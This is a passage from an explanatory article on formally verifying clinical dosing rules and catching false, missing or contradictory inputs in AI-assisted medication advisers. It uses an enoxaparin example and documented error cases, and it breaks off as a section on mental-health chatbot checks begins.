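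Researchers have been checking medical guidelines formally for decades. Shiffman and Greenes used decision tables to find gaps in a hepatitis B guideline. Later, in *Improving medical protocols by formal methods* (2006), ten Teije, Marcos and colleagues turned a US guideline on jaundice in newborns and a Dutch one on diabetes into formal programs and tested them with a theorem prover. One quality standard for jaundice allows at most one blood test for bilirubin, the pigment that causes the yellow colour, after light therapy ends. The attempt to prove that the guideline met this standard failed, revealing that a baby observed for more than 24 hours could have two tests. The proof succeeded once the team added three assumptions, such as that observation lasts less than 24 hours, which medical experts agreed covered most newborns. The experts considered most of the problems in the jaundice guideline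 minor, but rated about half of those in the diabetes guideline very serious and one extremely serious. The work took more than a person-year, partly because these guidelines describe treatment over time, which is much harder to formalise than a table.

### What a proof adds when a model finds the same faults

GPT-5.5 found as many faults in CIV-Bench as the solver did. The preprint had predicted that the solver would find more, and it reports that this was wrong. Newer models will presumably do at least as well as GPT-5.5, so it is fair to ask whether a hospital needs a solver.

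If the model reports a fault, its answer is as good as the solver's, because it includes an example patient that anyone can run through the table to check. But if the model reports no fault, there is no example to check, so the hospital has to rely on the model's past accuracy. Even a perfect score on 612 faults is compatible with missing about 6 in 1,000, and that estimate applies only to rules like those in the benchmark. If the solver reports no fault and the encoding is right, no input breaks the property, however unusual the table.

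The solver's much shorter computing time, which the preprint also emphasises, matters little here because a hospital may change its table only once a month, and six seconds per property is no burden. The stronger argument against a solver is that listing all the combinations is enough for small tables.

A solver checks only the properties it receives, so it would never reveal that the enoxaparin matrix has no column for spinal procedures. A model that has read the drug label might identify that omission. CIV-Bench didn't test this, but it would be sensible to have a model suggest missing conditions and properties, have a pharmacist choose among them, and have a solver prove the ones that matter.

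### Systems that apply logic to each case

Some systems apply formal logic to each new case instead of verifying the rules in advance. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, which matches patients to clinical trials. Language models translate the trial's requirements and the patient's record into formal statements, and an SMT solver decides whether the patient is eligible and which facts would change the decision. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) uses a solver to check whether the diagnosis in an AI-written radiology report follows from the findings in the same report. The check made the diagnoses more precise but also removed some correct ones.

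Such checks can catch a mistake in one report or decision, but they don't show that the rules are sound for the next patient. In VERDICT, a model also translates the requirements, so a mistranslated requirement could lead to a logical but wrong decision.

Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, divide the work by the type of information. Their system, HAIMEDA, helps an expert write reports on damaged medical devices for insurers and courts, so it doesn't make decisions about patients. Before the language model writes anything, a logical gate checks that the necessary facts are there. For one part of the report, the gate accepts either of two combinations:

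(device type and serial number and category) or (category and damage description and party involved)

A missing serial number rules out the first combination, but the second may still be complete. The gate stops the model only if both fail.

After the model writes its text, HAIMEDA checks dates, numbers and identifiers against the source material by matching patterns. A true statement can be worded in many ways, so pattern matching doesn't work for whole sentences. For these, HAIMEDA mainly turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how close the sentence is to the source. Sigloch and Benzmüller tested each part 100 times.

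| Part of the system | False content found | Missing content found |
|---|---|---|
| Logical gate on the inputs | Not applicable | 100% |
| Patterns for dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
| Rules for key phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Similarity of whole sentences | 72% | 65% |

It makes sense to use strict logic for facts with a fixed form and a looser method for free text. But the 83% figure shows that a deterministic check can still miss a lot. Comparing two identifiers is exact, so the misses probably came from identifiers and numbers that the patterns failed to find in the text. Without published false-alarm rates, it is also hard to judge how usable the checks are.

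The gate's perfect score shows that it found the missing facts it was supposed to find in 100 tests, but this isn't a proof about its rules. If the rules had omitted a necessary fact, the gate would have let the report through without it. As published, the final test also covers only the required conditions that the program has evaluated, so a skipped condition couldn't stop the report. Such a skip may never happen in practice, but a designer could prove in advance whether it can.

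For the enoxaparin adviser, the same division would apply strict rules to the dose, interval and clearance, and a looser check to the model's written explanation. The looser check should never be able to release a dose that the rules block.

### What stays unproved

A proof shows that the rules satisfy the stated properties, but not that the properties are clinically right. A solver can prove that nobody with a clearance below 30 gets a twice-daily dose, but it can't determine whether 30 is the right threshold. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* acknowledges this limit and adds that real contraindications often have exceptions, which the properties must also capture.

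The running software may also differ from the version that the solver checked. For example, a programmer may verify a table in which only one row can match, then install it in a program that takes the first matching row. The program may also round the clearance before looking it up. Solvers can treat numbers exactly, while most programs use approximations, so a clearance of exactly 30 may be computed as slightly less than 30.

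The best protection is to generate the solver's version and the running version from the same file. Lyu and colleagues go further and use the same rule definitions for both. They also evaluated their severity rules both ways at 32 points and found no differences. For the enoxaparin matrix, a tester can run all 18 combinations through the installed software, plus values on either side of 30, and compare the results with the verified table. Staff can repeat this quick test after every change.

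Calculations outside the table, such as the Cockcroft-Gault formula, need their own checks. To catch a missing factor for women, a programmer could add the formula to the encoding and have the solver search for a woman whose clearance is at least as high as that of a man with the same age, weight and creatinine. If the factor were missing, the solver would return an example immediately. But the formula multiplies and divides patient values by each other, which is harder to solve than comparing a number with a fixed threshold. Checks of more complicated properties are therefore more likely to time out, and the hospital must not count a timeout as a proof.

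Finally, a proof can't show whether the inputs are true. If the woman bled heavily last night and the software still records "no contraindication", the matrix will allow her 60 mg of enoxaparin without violating any property the solver proved.

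## Turning records and conversation into rule inputs

The enoxaparin matrix has rows for "unknown", so it refers the case to a person when an input is missing. But it has no row for an input that is definite but false, so it looks up the wrong combination of conditions and returns the action for that combination every time, even though the proof from the previous section still holds.

### Pounds stored as kilograms

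The 80-year-old woman weighs 60 kg, which is 132 lb. Suppose a nurse reads 132 from a scale that shows pounds and types it into a field that the software treats as kilograms. The code then calculates her creatinine clearance as

(140 − 80) × 132 / (72 × 1.5) × 0.85 = 62.3 mL/min

instead of 28.3. That moves her from row 4 of the matrix to row 5, which allows 1 mg/kg every 12 hours, and at the recorded weight this is 132 mg. She would get 264 mg a day instead of 60 mg, or 4.4 times the correct amount. The wrong weight does its damage twice. It makes each injection 2.2 times too large, and it hides her poor kidney function, which doubles the number of injections.

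As the section on limits showed, 132 mg passes both the 150 mg limit and the per-kilogram limit, which rises with the recorded weight. A daily limit based on the same weight rises too. Row 5 also allows 1.5 mg/kg once a day, but the 150 mg limit would block the resulting 198 mg dose. So the layer catches the error only if the model proposes the once-daily regimen.

Patient Safety Solutions' *Medication Dosage Miscalculations* (2020) describes a similar overdose, though it took two mistakes rather than the one wrong number in the enoxaparin example. Someone calculated a dose from a weight in pounds, then prescribed the full amount twice a day instead of splitting it. The result was more than four times the intended dose.

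*A Weighty Mistake* (Bokser, 2013) describes a 17-month-old girl who came to an emergency department with an infection around the eye. The triage nurse recorded her weight of 25 lb as 25 kg, and the doctors prescribed 225 mg of an antibiotic three times a day when she needed 113 mg. She had taken four of the larger doses before her mother, a medical student, noticed the weight on the discharge papers. She had only mild diarrhoea. Bokser also cites 479 reports of medication errors involving patients' weight, of which 322 (67%) reached the patient. These reports don't show how common such errors are, but they suggest that later checks often miss them.

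### Which unit errors a plausibility check can catch

Many laboratories report creatinine in micromoles per litre (µmol/L) instead of mg/dL. The woman's 1.5 mg/dL is 133 µmol/L. If the software reads 133 as mg/dL, a range check that accepts only values from 0.3 to 20 mg/dL will reject it, because no patient has a creatinine anywhere near that high.

The same kind of check fails for her weight, and arithmetic shows why. Suppose a check accepts values from L to U, and a unit error multiplies the true value v by k. The check catches the error when k × v > U. For it to catch the error in every patient whose true value is in the range, it has to work for the smallest value too:

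k × L > U, or equivalently U / L < k

For creatinine, U / L is 20 / 0.3, or about 67, which is less than k (88.4), so the check catches every unit mix-up. For adult weights from 35 to 250 kg, U / L is about 7 and k is only 2.2, so the check catches a mix-up only in patients who weigh more than about 113 kg. A narrower range of 50 to 109 kg would catch every mix-up among the patients it accepts, but it would also reject many adults whose weight is correct.

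Every number is worth checking for plausibility, but the developer should work out which unit errors the check can detect. Weight needs to be compared with other information about the same patient.

### Errors in codes, identity, time and negation

Inputs can also be false for reasons other than units. In each row of this table, the software has a definite value and the matrix releases a dose.

| Error | What the software uses | What is true | Dose released |
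|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Weight 132 kg | 132 lb | 132 mg every 12 hours |
| Code mapping | No contraindication, because the software doesn't recognise an old code for heparin-induced thrombocytopenia | She had it two months ago | 60 mg once a day |
| Wrong patient | Creatinine 0.8, from the woman in the next bed | 1.5 | 60 mg every 12 hours |
| Wrong time | Creatinine 1.0, from last month | 1.5 today | 60 mg every 12 hours |
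| Negation | "No bleeding", from a note that reads "bleeding has not stopped" | Active major bleeding | 60 mg once a day |
| No field | No contraindication on the coded allergy list | A scanned letter describes a severe allergy to heparin | 60 mg once a day |

Code can catch some identity and time errors if each value includes the patient's identifier and the time of the measurement. It can then reject a creatinine result that belongs to another patient or is more than, say, two days old. It can't catch a blood tube labeled with the wrong patient's name, because the identifier will match.

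A number can also be right but refer to the wrong period. PSNet's *Medication Overdose* discusses a breast cancer patient who died after receiving the planned four-day total of a chemotherapy drug on each of the four days. It also warns that the "d" in "mg/kg/d" can mean "day" or "dose". For a drug taken three times a day, the two readings differ threefold. An input structure should therefore record "per dose", "per day" or "per course" in a separate field.

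Negation errors matter most for yes-or-no inputs. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had language models write notes from transcripts of primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments on 25 transcripts each, varying the prompts and the steps the model followed, and doctors checked all 12,999 sentences in the notes. The transcripts did not support 191 of the sentences (1.47%), and 56 of these errors involved negation. The notes averaged 29 sentences each, so there was about one negation error for every eight notes.

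The total includes experiments with poor prompts, and today's models may well do better. But a doctor who reads a whole note might notice that one sentence contradicts the rest, while the matrix can't detect the contradiction because it receives only the "yes" or "no".

### The Septra overdose

In 2013, a 16-year-old boy in a San Francisco university hospital took 38½ tablets of Septra, a common antibiotic, instead of one. Robert Wachter, a physician at the same university, reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor*, which the blog Isegoria excerpts at length.

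The boy weighed 38.6 kg. Hospital policy required weight-based orders for children under 40 kg, so his doctor ordered 5 mg/kg, and the computer calculated 193 mg. The standard tablet contains 160 mg. A second policy stopped the pharmacist from approving a dose that differed from the tablet by more than 5%, so he asked the doctor to order 160 mg instead. She typed 160 and clicked "Accept". But for children under 40 kg, the unit on the ordering screen defaulted to mg per kg. She had ordered

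160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg

which is about 38½ tablets.

The system did raise an alert, but Wachter, quoted in EyeWorld, said the doctor had many other tasks and assumed it was just another annoying alert. The nurse was surprised by the dose and scanned the barcode on the first tablet. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), the scan indicated that 39 tablets was correct. It compared the tablet with the order, which was wrong. The boy had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

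Even a generous hard limit of ten tablets would have stopped the order, regardless of the unit or weight settings. In this respect, the Septra error was easier to catch than the mistake of reading the woman's pounds as kilograms, which makes each injection only 2.2 times the intended dose.

The case also shows that a safety rule can lead to a false input. The doctor's first order was reasonable, but the 5% policy made her enter it again, and the error came with the second entry. A checking layer that blocks an order often forces re-entry too, so its developers should run every check again on the corrected order.

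Wachter points out that the screen could have left the unit blank and forced the doctor to choose. Few systems do this, because it adds many clicks. Extra fields add almost no work for a language model, so there is little excuse for giving its form a default unit.

### The QRISK2 fault

The Septra error affected one patient, but an error in translating between two medical coding systems can affect everyone whose record contains the mistranslated codes.

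QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. English general practitioners use it to help decide whom to offer a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The software company TPP built QRISK2 into SystmOne, its record system. In April 2016, TPP found that scores since 2009 might be wrong.

According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP gave two causes for the QRISK2 fault. Some clinical codes were missing from the tool before TPP integrated it, and TPP then made errors when it matched QRISK2's Read 2 codes to the CTV3 codes in SystmOne. If a disease code has no match, a calculator will presumably treat the patient as not having that disease. TPP estimated that the fault had affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices.

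The harm was probably modest. MHRA (2016), the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, said that scores could be too high or too low but that the overall risk to patients was low. Geddes wrote in *In full*, a letter from NHS England to the practices, that the average change in score was relatively small. The main danger was to patients whose score had crossed a treatment threshold. National guidance recommended offering statins above a risk of 10% if lifestyle changes were not enough, so a patient with a score of 9 instead of 11 might not have been offered one. A small error could also matter for the woman with the clot, because her clearance of 28.3 is so close to the threshold of 30.

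The fault appeared only when SystmOne filled in the calculator from the patient's record. The score was right if a doctor cleared the form and typed in the values, and the online version also worked. So the formula was correct throughout the seven years of wrong scores, and a proof about it would not have revealed the fault.

Before release, a developer can fill in the inputs for a set of patients once by software and once by hand, then compare them field by field. Comparing the final scores is less useful, because small differences look harmless and two errors can cancel out. Inventing one test patient for every code in the translation table works better than choosing patients at random. If one patient in 1,000 has a certain code, a random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of missing it.

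Typing every input by hand is not a good permanent solution. *QRISK3 calculator*, a help page from the supplier Ardens on the successor to QRISK2, warns of human error when staff ask patients about risk factors, check the records and enter the values online.

Some of the damage was also hard to undo. Geddes's letter notes that if a patient was already taking a statin, nobody could calculate their risk without the drug, because it had lowered their cholesterol. The letter suggests discussing this uncertainty with the patient and, if they wish, trying a period without the statin.

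### Facts that have no field

A rule can use only information that the record stores in a format the rule was written to handle. The hospital's rule-based system mentioned in the first section missed every true risk in groups such as frail elderly patients, although the hospital had maintained it for over 20 years. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* presents PharmGraph-Auditor, a system that found most of these risks by having a language model read the text.

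The study covered 100 real inpatient prescriptions and checked each for five kinds of risk. A senior pharmacist identified 37 true problems with the help of PharmGraph-Auditor's own drug database. The same pharmacist had first reviewed the prescriptions from memory. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Reviewer | True problems found (of 37) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist, from memory | 17 | 0 |
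| Hospital's rule-based system | 25 | 23 |
| PharmGraph-Auditor | 26 | 9 |

Overall, PharmGraph-Auditor found only one more problem than the rules did. Since it did so much better on frail patients and similar groups, it presumably missed problems elsewhere that the rules caught. Its clearer advantage was fewer false alarms. Real records were evidently harder than the test that produced the 95% detection rate given in the first section. In that test, a language model wrote faulty prescriptions by deliberately breaking the instructions in drug documents. The comparison with the rules may favour PharmGraph-Auditor, because its own database helped determine the right answers.

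These results support adding a fact extractor for inputs that have no field, but not replacing the fields that already work. For the woman with the clot, the software should take her creatinine from the laboratory system and use a model only to search the notes for things like a recent bleed.

### Questions in everyday language

Conversation is harder to structure than a hospital record because people leave out details and describe time loosely. DoseBench, the test set in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, contains 230 questions about acetaminophen and ibuprofen, mostly from Reddit. The paper's rule-based checker, described in the first section, extracts facts with word lists and text patterns.

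That checker could not parse 189 of the 230 questions, or 82%. In 162 of these, it failed to extract the timing. It lacked a rule for only 3 questions, so writing more dosing rules would have made almost no difference.

The checker gave a verdict on the remaining 38 questions and got 13 (34%) right. Answering "no" to every question in the benchmark would be right 50% of the time. One reason may be that the checker doesn't always test the dose in the question. If the label recommends a dose, the checker uses that amount for the next dose instead. Someone who asks about taking 1,500 mg could then get an answer about 1,000 mg.

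Eight language models answered the same questions without the checker. They could interpret the wording, but only 45–62% of their answers were correct, and they approved between 14% and 61% of the doses that the rules prohibited. GPT-4o-mini, for example, approved 2,000 mg of acetaminophen twice a day. It read the question correctly and found that the total was within the daily limit of 4,000 mg, but it did not apply the 1,000 mg limit for a single dose.

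The next step is to have a model extract the product, doses and times, and have code apply every limit. DoseBench did not test this combination, which would probably beat both of the methods it did test. Its figures may also understate what current models can do, because the newest model it tested, GPT-5.6-terra, ran with its reasoning turned off.

### A valid form can hold a false value

A developer can make a model's output easier for code to read by imposing a schema, a formal description of the fields and their allowed values. For the enoxaparin adviser, the schema might require a number for weight, "kg" or "lb" for its unit, and "yes", "no" or "unknown" for active bleeding. Some software enforces the schema while the model writes by allowing only text that fits it, so the code can always read the output.

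But a weight of 132, a unit of "kg" and a bleeding status of "no" would satisfy this schema even if the patient weighs 132 lb and is bleeding. In DoseBench, responses often had the right format but the wrong answer. The prompt asked the models for a fixed set of fields, and 9,185 of 9,200 responses (99.8%) had a usable decision and confidence score, but the best model got only 62% of the questions right.

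A schema helps a model find more of the facts. In another part of the PharmGraph-Auditor study, models extracted dosing rules, contraindications and interactions from 100 drug documents, and the researchers compared the results with a pharmacist's. GPT-4o found 49% of the facts without a schema, 77% with one, and 85% when each document section went to a specialised prompt with its own part of the schema.

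Even then, about 20% of the numerical and conditional records that GPT-4o extracted were wrong, as were 12.5% of those from Qwen3-32B, the best of the three models on this measure. These were facts about drugs rather than patients, and the models are no longer new, but extracting patient data is much the same task. The model has to find a number in a text, along with its unit and the conditions under which it applies.

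An extraction step can also increase errors. In one experiment, Asgari and colleagues had the model break each consultation into short facts before writing the note. Compared with an earlier experiment that used a structured prompt, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. Major errors are those that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

Fact extractors may still work, because they answer a few fixed questions, whereas this model had to list everything in the conversation. Clear instructions also helped. When a later prompt told the model to preserve quantities, include important negations and list each drug with its dose and frequency, major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. Each experiment used only 25 consultations, so the small counts don't mean much, but the difference between 4 and 25 is hard to dismiss.

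Some developers add a confidence score to the schema and send low-scoring values to a person. This would not have worked well in DoseBench, where GPT-5.6-terra's average confidence was 0.92 when it was right and 0.86 when it was wrong.

### Amazon Pharmacy's MEDIC

MEDIC, an early system that combined extraction with rules, was used by Amazon Pharmacy to write directions for patients. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the task. A doctor may write "500 mg before procedure", and a technician has to turn this into "take one tablet by mouth before procedure". Mistakes at this step can kill a patient, for example if someone who should take methotrexate capsules once a week gets directions to take them once a day.

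MEDIC worked in three steps:

1. Rules put the doctor's text into a standard form.
2. A small language model, trained on 1,000 directions that experts had labelled and on synthetic examples, extracted parts such as the verb, dose, route and frequency.
3. Rules assembled these parts into a sentence, using a database of drugs.

The last step stopped if a part conflicted with the database or had more than one value. It also stopped if the frequency was missing, if a dose had no verb, or if a tablet or capsule had no dose.

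On 1,200 prescriptions, two language models that wrote the directions themselves made more errors than MEDIC. A model trained on 1.5 million directions made 1.51 times as many, and a version of Claude given ten examples made 4.38 times as many. Both models are now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of how a current model would perform.

MEDIC produced directions in only about 80% of cases. In those cases, the model trained on 1.5 million directions made 42% fewer errors than MEDIC. That model did worse overall because it also wrote directions, with misleadingly high confidence, for the difficult cases that MEDIC's rules left to people.

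In live use, MEDIC reduced near-misses by 33%. Near-misses were errors that pharmacists caught and sent back before the medicine reached the patient, so the figure excludes errors they missed.

MEDIC's rules mostly test whether the extracted parts are complete and consistent. If the model extracts "once daily" from a prescription for weekly methotrexate, the output still has one verb, one dose and one frequency, so it passes these checks. Only the comparison with the database could catch the error, and only if the database lists the permitted frequencies for methotrexate. In Stanford's *AI ‘copilot’ reduces prescription errors that put patients at risk*, Mohsen Bayati, one of MEDIC's developers, says that training barely penalises a model for changing "weekly" to "daily". A hard limit on frequency is worth adding for a handful of drugs like methotrexate.

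### Checks on definite inputs

The easiest improvement is to store a coded unit with every number, so the software receives "132 lb" and converts it to 59.9 kg. This prevents errors between programs, such as when a scale sends pounds to a record that stores kilograms. It doesn't prevent errors when a person or a model picks the wrong unit, so Bokser recommends removing the choice of unit. Scales for children should show only kilograms, staff should see only kilograms in the record, and ideally the scale should send the weight to the record automatically. A fact extractor should copy the number and unit as they appear in the text and leave the conversion to code.

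The extractor can also return the sentence from which it took each value. Code can then confirm that the sentence is in this patient's record and contains the number. This should stop most invented values, but it doesn't show that the sentence is true or that the model understood it. A genuine quotation may lack a unit, as in "Weight 132", or be out of date, as with "no bleeding" from an admission two years ago. PharmGraph-Auditor required every fact taken from the drug documents to include its source text, and many of the facts were still wrong. The main benefit is that a person can check one sentence instead of reading the whole record.

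The best automatic check for the pounds error compares the new weight with earlier ones. Bokser suggests a warning when a new weight differs from the last one by more than about 10%. If the woman weighed 61 kg last month, the software would accept 55 to 67 kg without a warning, but 132 kg would trigger one. The code could also detect that 132 is about 2.2 times 61 and prompt the nurse to check whether the weight was in pounds.

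If there is no earlier weight, the software can compare the entry with normal weights for the patient's age. Only 2% of girls the toddler's age weigh more than 12.9 kg, and her recorded weight was 25 kg, almost twice that. State of Oregon's *EPIC Weight Alert* shows such a warning in use. Someone entered 5.2 kg for a 14-month-old girl, and the software projected 10 kg and prompted the user to confirm the weight. Age is less useful for adults, whose weights vary much more, so height would be a better check for the woman. If she is 160 cm tall, 132 kg gives her a body mass index of about 52, which is possible but unusual enough to justify asking the user to confirm it.

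These warnings should be soft, because a patient with heart failure can gain a lot of fluid quickly. The comparison is also reliable only if the earlier value is right. If the record already contains an incorrect 132 kg, the warning will appear when a nurse enters the correct 60 kg, and a hurried nurse might change it back to 132 kg. The warning should show both values with their dates and prompt for a new measurement.

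Another option is to extract each input twice and refer any disagreement to a person. This works best when the two readers' errors are independent, which they often aren't. If each reader is wrong in 2% of cases and the errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 0.04% of cases. If half of the errors are already in the record, both readers will repeat them, and about 1% of inputs will be wrong without any disagreement, 25 times as many as with independent errors.

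Different people can also make the same mistake. The Alberta College of Pharmacy's *Cautionary tale* (2009) describes a prescription for liquid Septra that specified 145 mg of trimethoprim, one of its two ingredients. Two pharmacies each calculated the volume from the other ingredient, which is five times as concentrated, so both supplied a fifth of the right dose.

Asking the same model repeatedly is weaker still. In DoseBench, GPT-5.6-terra's five answers to a question agreed 94% of the time on average, but the model was right on only 55% of the questions. A second extraction is most useful when it draws on a different source. For example, the software could compare the weight in the record with the weight on the anaesthetist's form, or the drug list in a note with what the pharmacy dispensed.

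The last safeguard is a person, and some evidence suggests that people and models catch different errors. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* cites a study by Ong and colleagues in which a model and a physician together detected more medication errors than either alone.

However, confirmation can easily become a formality. A doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse all handled the Septra order. Wachter also describes a flight simulator study in which all 21 pilots who saw a false engine fire warning shut down a working engine. Two-thirds of them later remembered another indicator confirming the fire, but there was none.

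It is better to ask for confirmation of only the one or two values that matter most, and to ask someone who can see the patient. A "Confirm inputs?" prompt with a list of ten values encourages people to click without checking. Bokser suspects that a doctor who had to write out "25 kilograms" or "55 pounds" might have realised that it couldn't be the toddler's weight. For the woman with the clot, the screen could show "132 kg (291 lb)" and ask the nurse at the bedside to re-enter the weight from the scale. The patient could also confirm her weight if asked in pounds.

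Software can help choose which values to ask about by rerunning the matrix with slightly different inputs. At the woman's true weight, raising her weight by 10% or lowering her creatinine by 10% changes the row, so both values are worth checking. If her clearance were 15, neither change would matter. This test complements the comparison with earlier values, which would accept 64 kg without a warning even though that weight doubles her daily dose. Rerunning the matrix would not find the pounds error, because a clearance of 62.3 is far from the threshold.

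A hospital should test the input step separately from the rules. Clinicians can read a few hundred records, write down the correct inputs and compare them with the software's. They should count errors that would change the action separately. If they find no errors in 200 records, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 15 patients in every 1,000. For a drug like enoxaparin, that may be too many errors to rely on the matrix alone.

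## Handling missing, uncertain and contradictory inputs

Missing inputs are easier to handle than false ones, as long as someone has decided what the layer should do about them, because code can easily detect an empty field but often can't detect a false weight. If the software finds no creatinine result for the 80-year-old woman with the clot, row 3 of the enoxaparin matrix sends her case to a person, but the right next step depends on why the result is missing.

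### Four reasons for an empty field

| State | Example | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Not measured | Nobody has taken blood | A blood test |
| Not recorded | Another hospital measured it yesterday, but the result never arrived | A call to that hospital |
| Not extracted | An admission note contains "creat 1.5", but the fact extractor missed it | Reading the note again |
| Recorded inconsistently | The laboratory system has 1.5, and a note gives the same result as 1.0 | Checking the laboratory's original report |

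If the software reports all four as "unknown", the pharmacist who receives the case has to work out which one applies, and might order a blood test for a result that is already in the notes.

In *Can Prenatal Services Learn from Pregnancy Outcomes?*, Mureșan, Mureșan and colleagues (2026) found these differences in 16 years of records from a Romanian pregnancy-scanning centre. The centre does not deliver babies, so it learns about births only if someone sends the information back. Its records included the type of delivery for 57.1% of pregnancies from 2010–2014 but only 10.7% from 2024–2026, although there has been less time to complete the recent records. Links to the maternity hospitals could recover many of the missing facts, but not umbilical blood gas results, because those tests were not part of the care the study covered. When a record contained contradictory values, the team did not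 pick one arbitrarily.

A developer can record why a value is missing. HL7, which publishes standards for exchanging health records, has a list of 15 codes for this purpose, called *DataAbsentReason*. The codes include "not performed", "not asked", "asked but unknown", "temporarily unknown" (for example, when a blood sample is still in the laboratory) and "as text", for a value that exists only in prose. None of the codes covers two values that disagree, so a developer has to add one.

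Free-text notes may omit a fact because nobody thought it worth writing down. *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research* warns against assuming that a patient has a home because the notes don't mention homelessness, since not every clinician asks or records the answer. The same caution applies to contraindications, but to different degrees. A nurse would probably write down a heavy bleed, so a recent nursing note that doesn't mention one is fairly good evidence that there wasn't one. Few notes state that a patient has never had heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, so a note that doesn't mention it is much weaker evidence that the patient never had it.

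### Defaults that nobody chose

A program always does something with a missing value, even if nobody has decided what. In HL7's *Clinical Quality Language Release 1*, a language for writing clinical rules, comparing a missing value with a number gives "unknown" rather than true or false. But a filter keeps only the entries for which its condition is true, so it ignores the unknown ones. Suppose a programmer writes the kidney rule for enoxaparin in one of these two ways:

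- Block the twice-daily dose if clearance is below 30.
- Allow the twice-daily dose only if clearance is 30 or above.

The two versions give the same result for every known clearance. If the clearance is missing, neither condition is true, so the first version releases the dose and the second withholds it. A request to clarify the language's guide, HL7's *I would avoid this comparison "null is not equivalent to false"*, makes the same point with an example in which changing a condition from "at least 120 days" to "less than 120 days" reverses how the filter effectively treats hospital stays of unknown length. It is therefore safer to write a rule as a condition for allowing a dose than as a condition for blocking it.

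A check that never ran can also look like one that the patient passed. In *Proactive Geriatric Medication Management and Deprescribing Efforts in Swiss Nursing Home Residents*, the researchers checked doses against kidney function only for residents who had an available estimate of it. For the others, the absence of a kidney alert meant only that nobody had checked. A screen should show "not checked" in such cases.

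### Four responses to a missing creatinine

The layer can assume the dangerous value, assume the normal value, request the value or refer the decision to a person. The table applies each response to the woman with the clot, first with her true clearance of 28.3 and then with the 42.5 she would have if her creatinine were 1.0.

| Response | What she gets | If her clearance is 28.3 | If her clearance is 42.5 |
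|---|---|---|---|
| Assume it is below 30 | 60 mg once a day | Correct | Half the standard twice-daily total |
| Assume it is 30 or above | 60 mg every 12 hours | Twice the correct daily dose | Correct |
| Ask for a blood test | Nothing until the result arrives | Correct but late | Correct but late |
| Refer the decision | Whatever the pharmacist or doctor decides | Depends on their judgement | Depends on their judgement |

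Fail-closed means assuming the dangerous value, which here leads to a dose rather than a refusal. That dose protects her from bleeding but may leave the clot undertreated. The National Patient Safety Agency's *Reducing treatment dose errors with low molecular weight heparins* (2010), a British review of the class of drugs that includes enoxaparin, warns of harm from both overdosing and underdosing. It cites a study of 10,687 patients in which 18.7% received too much enoxaparin and 29.2% too little. The patients who received too much had more major bleeding and more deaths. No single assumed value for her clearance minimizes the risks of both bleeding and clotting, so somebody has to decide which harm matters more.

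It is riskier to assume a normal creatinine value for her than for most patients. At her age and weight, any creatinine above about 1.42 mg/dL puts her clearance below 30 mL/min. For a 50-year-old woman who weighs 80 kg, the threshold is 2.83 mg/dL. The agency describes a similar patient, who weighed 54.7 kg and had poor kidney function. A doctor prescribed that patient 100 mg twice a day instead of 55 mg once a day, almost four times the correct daily dose.

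Asking for missing information works if the information exists or someone can obtain it quickly. Field, Rochon and colleagues (2009), in *Computerized Clinical Decision Support During Medication Ordering for Long-term Care Residents*, tested prescribing alerts for people with poor kidney function in a randomised trial. When alerts prompted doctors to obtain missing information, final orders were appropriate 1.8 times as often in the units with alerts as in the others, although the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.4.

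A stricter approach is to make the field compulsory. *Safety spotlight* (2024) from MNSI, the body that investigates maternity safety in England, suggests that hospitals check whether their systems require weight, kidney function and the reason for treatment before generating a heparin prescription. But a hurried doctor may enter a guess, so a possibly false value is recorded as if it were known. A compulsory field should therefore accept "not known", and the system should then apply its rules for unknown values.

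### When the missing value doesn't matter yet

The woman's first injection is 60 mg whatever her creatinine, because both schedules start with 1 mg per kg and differ only in whether a second injection follows after 12 hours. The layer could release only that injection, request a blood test and hold the next injection until the result arrives. This combines two of the four responses and avoids the main drawback of each.

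It also matches the official advice. The National Patient Safety Agency recommends that staff give the first dose without waiting for the kidney test, but make every effort to base later doses on it. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, recommends starting treatment for a suspected clot without waiting for the blood results and reviewing them within 24 hours. The layer needs a shorter deadline, because the second injection on the twice-daily schedule is due after 12 hours. It would also have to exclude the 1.5 mg/kg schedule, which starts with 90 mg, and confirm that she hasn't already had an injection elsewhere.

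A developer can apply this idea to any rules matrix. The code runs the matrix once for every value the missing input could have and compares the results. If they all allow the same next step, the layer can release it. For example, if the woman were bleeding, every possible clearance would lead to "block", so the layer could make that decision without a creatinine result.

The method also works for contradictions. If one chart gives her weight as 60 kg and another from the same morning gives 62 kg, her clearance is 28.3 or 29.3. She gets one injection a day either way, and the 2 mg difference in dose is harmless. If the second chart gives 66 kg instead, her clearance by that chart is 31.2 and the matrix allows two injections a day, so a nurse has to weigh her again. Software that used the most recent entry or the average would hide the disagreement, and the average of 63 kg would put her clearance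 at 29.8, barely below the threshold.

### Clinician-led rules for mental-health chatbots

Lyu and colleagues, whose solver proofs appeared in an earlier section, provide the most detailed measurements of the drawbacks of a fail-closed default. Their checking layer takes one user message and one chatbot reply, then releases or blocks the reply.

The researchers drafted four checks from published guidelines. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology, who were members of the team, then corrected and finalised them:

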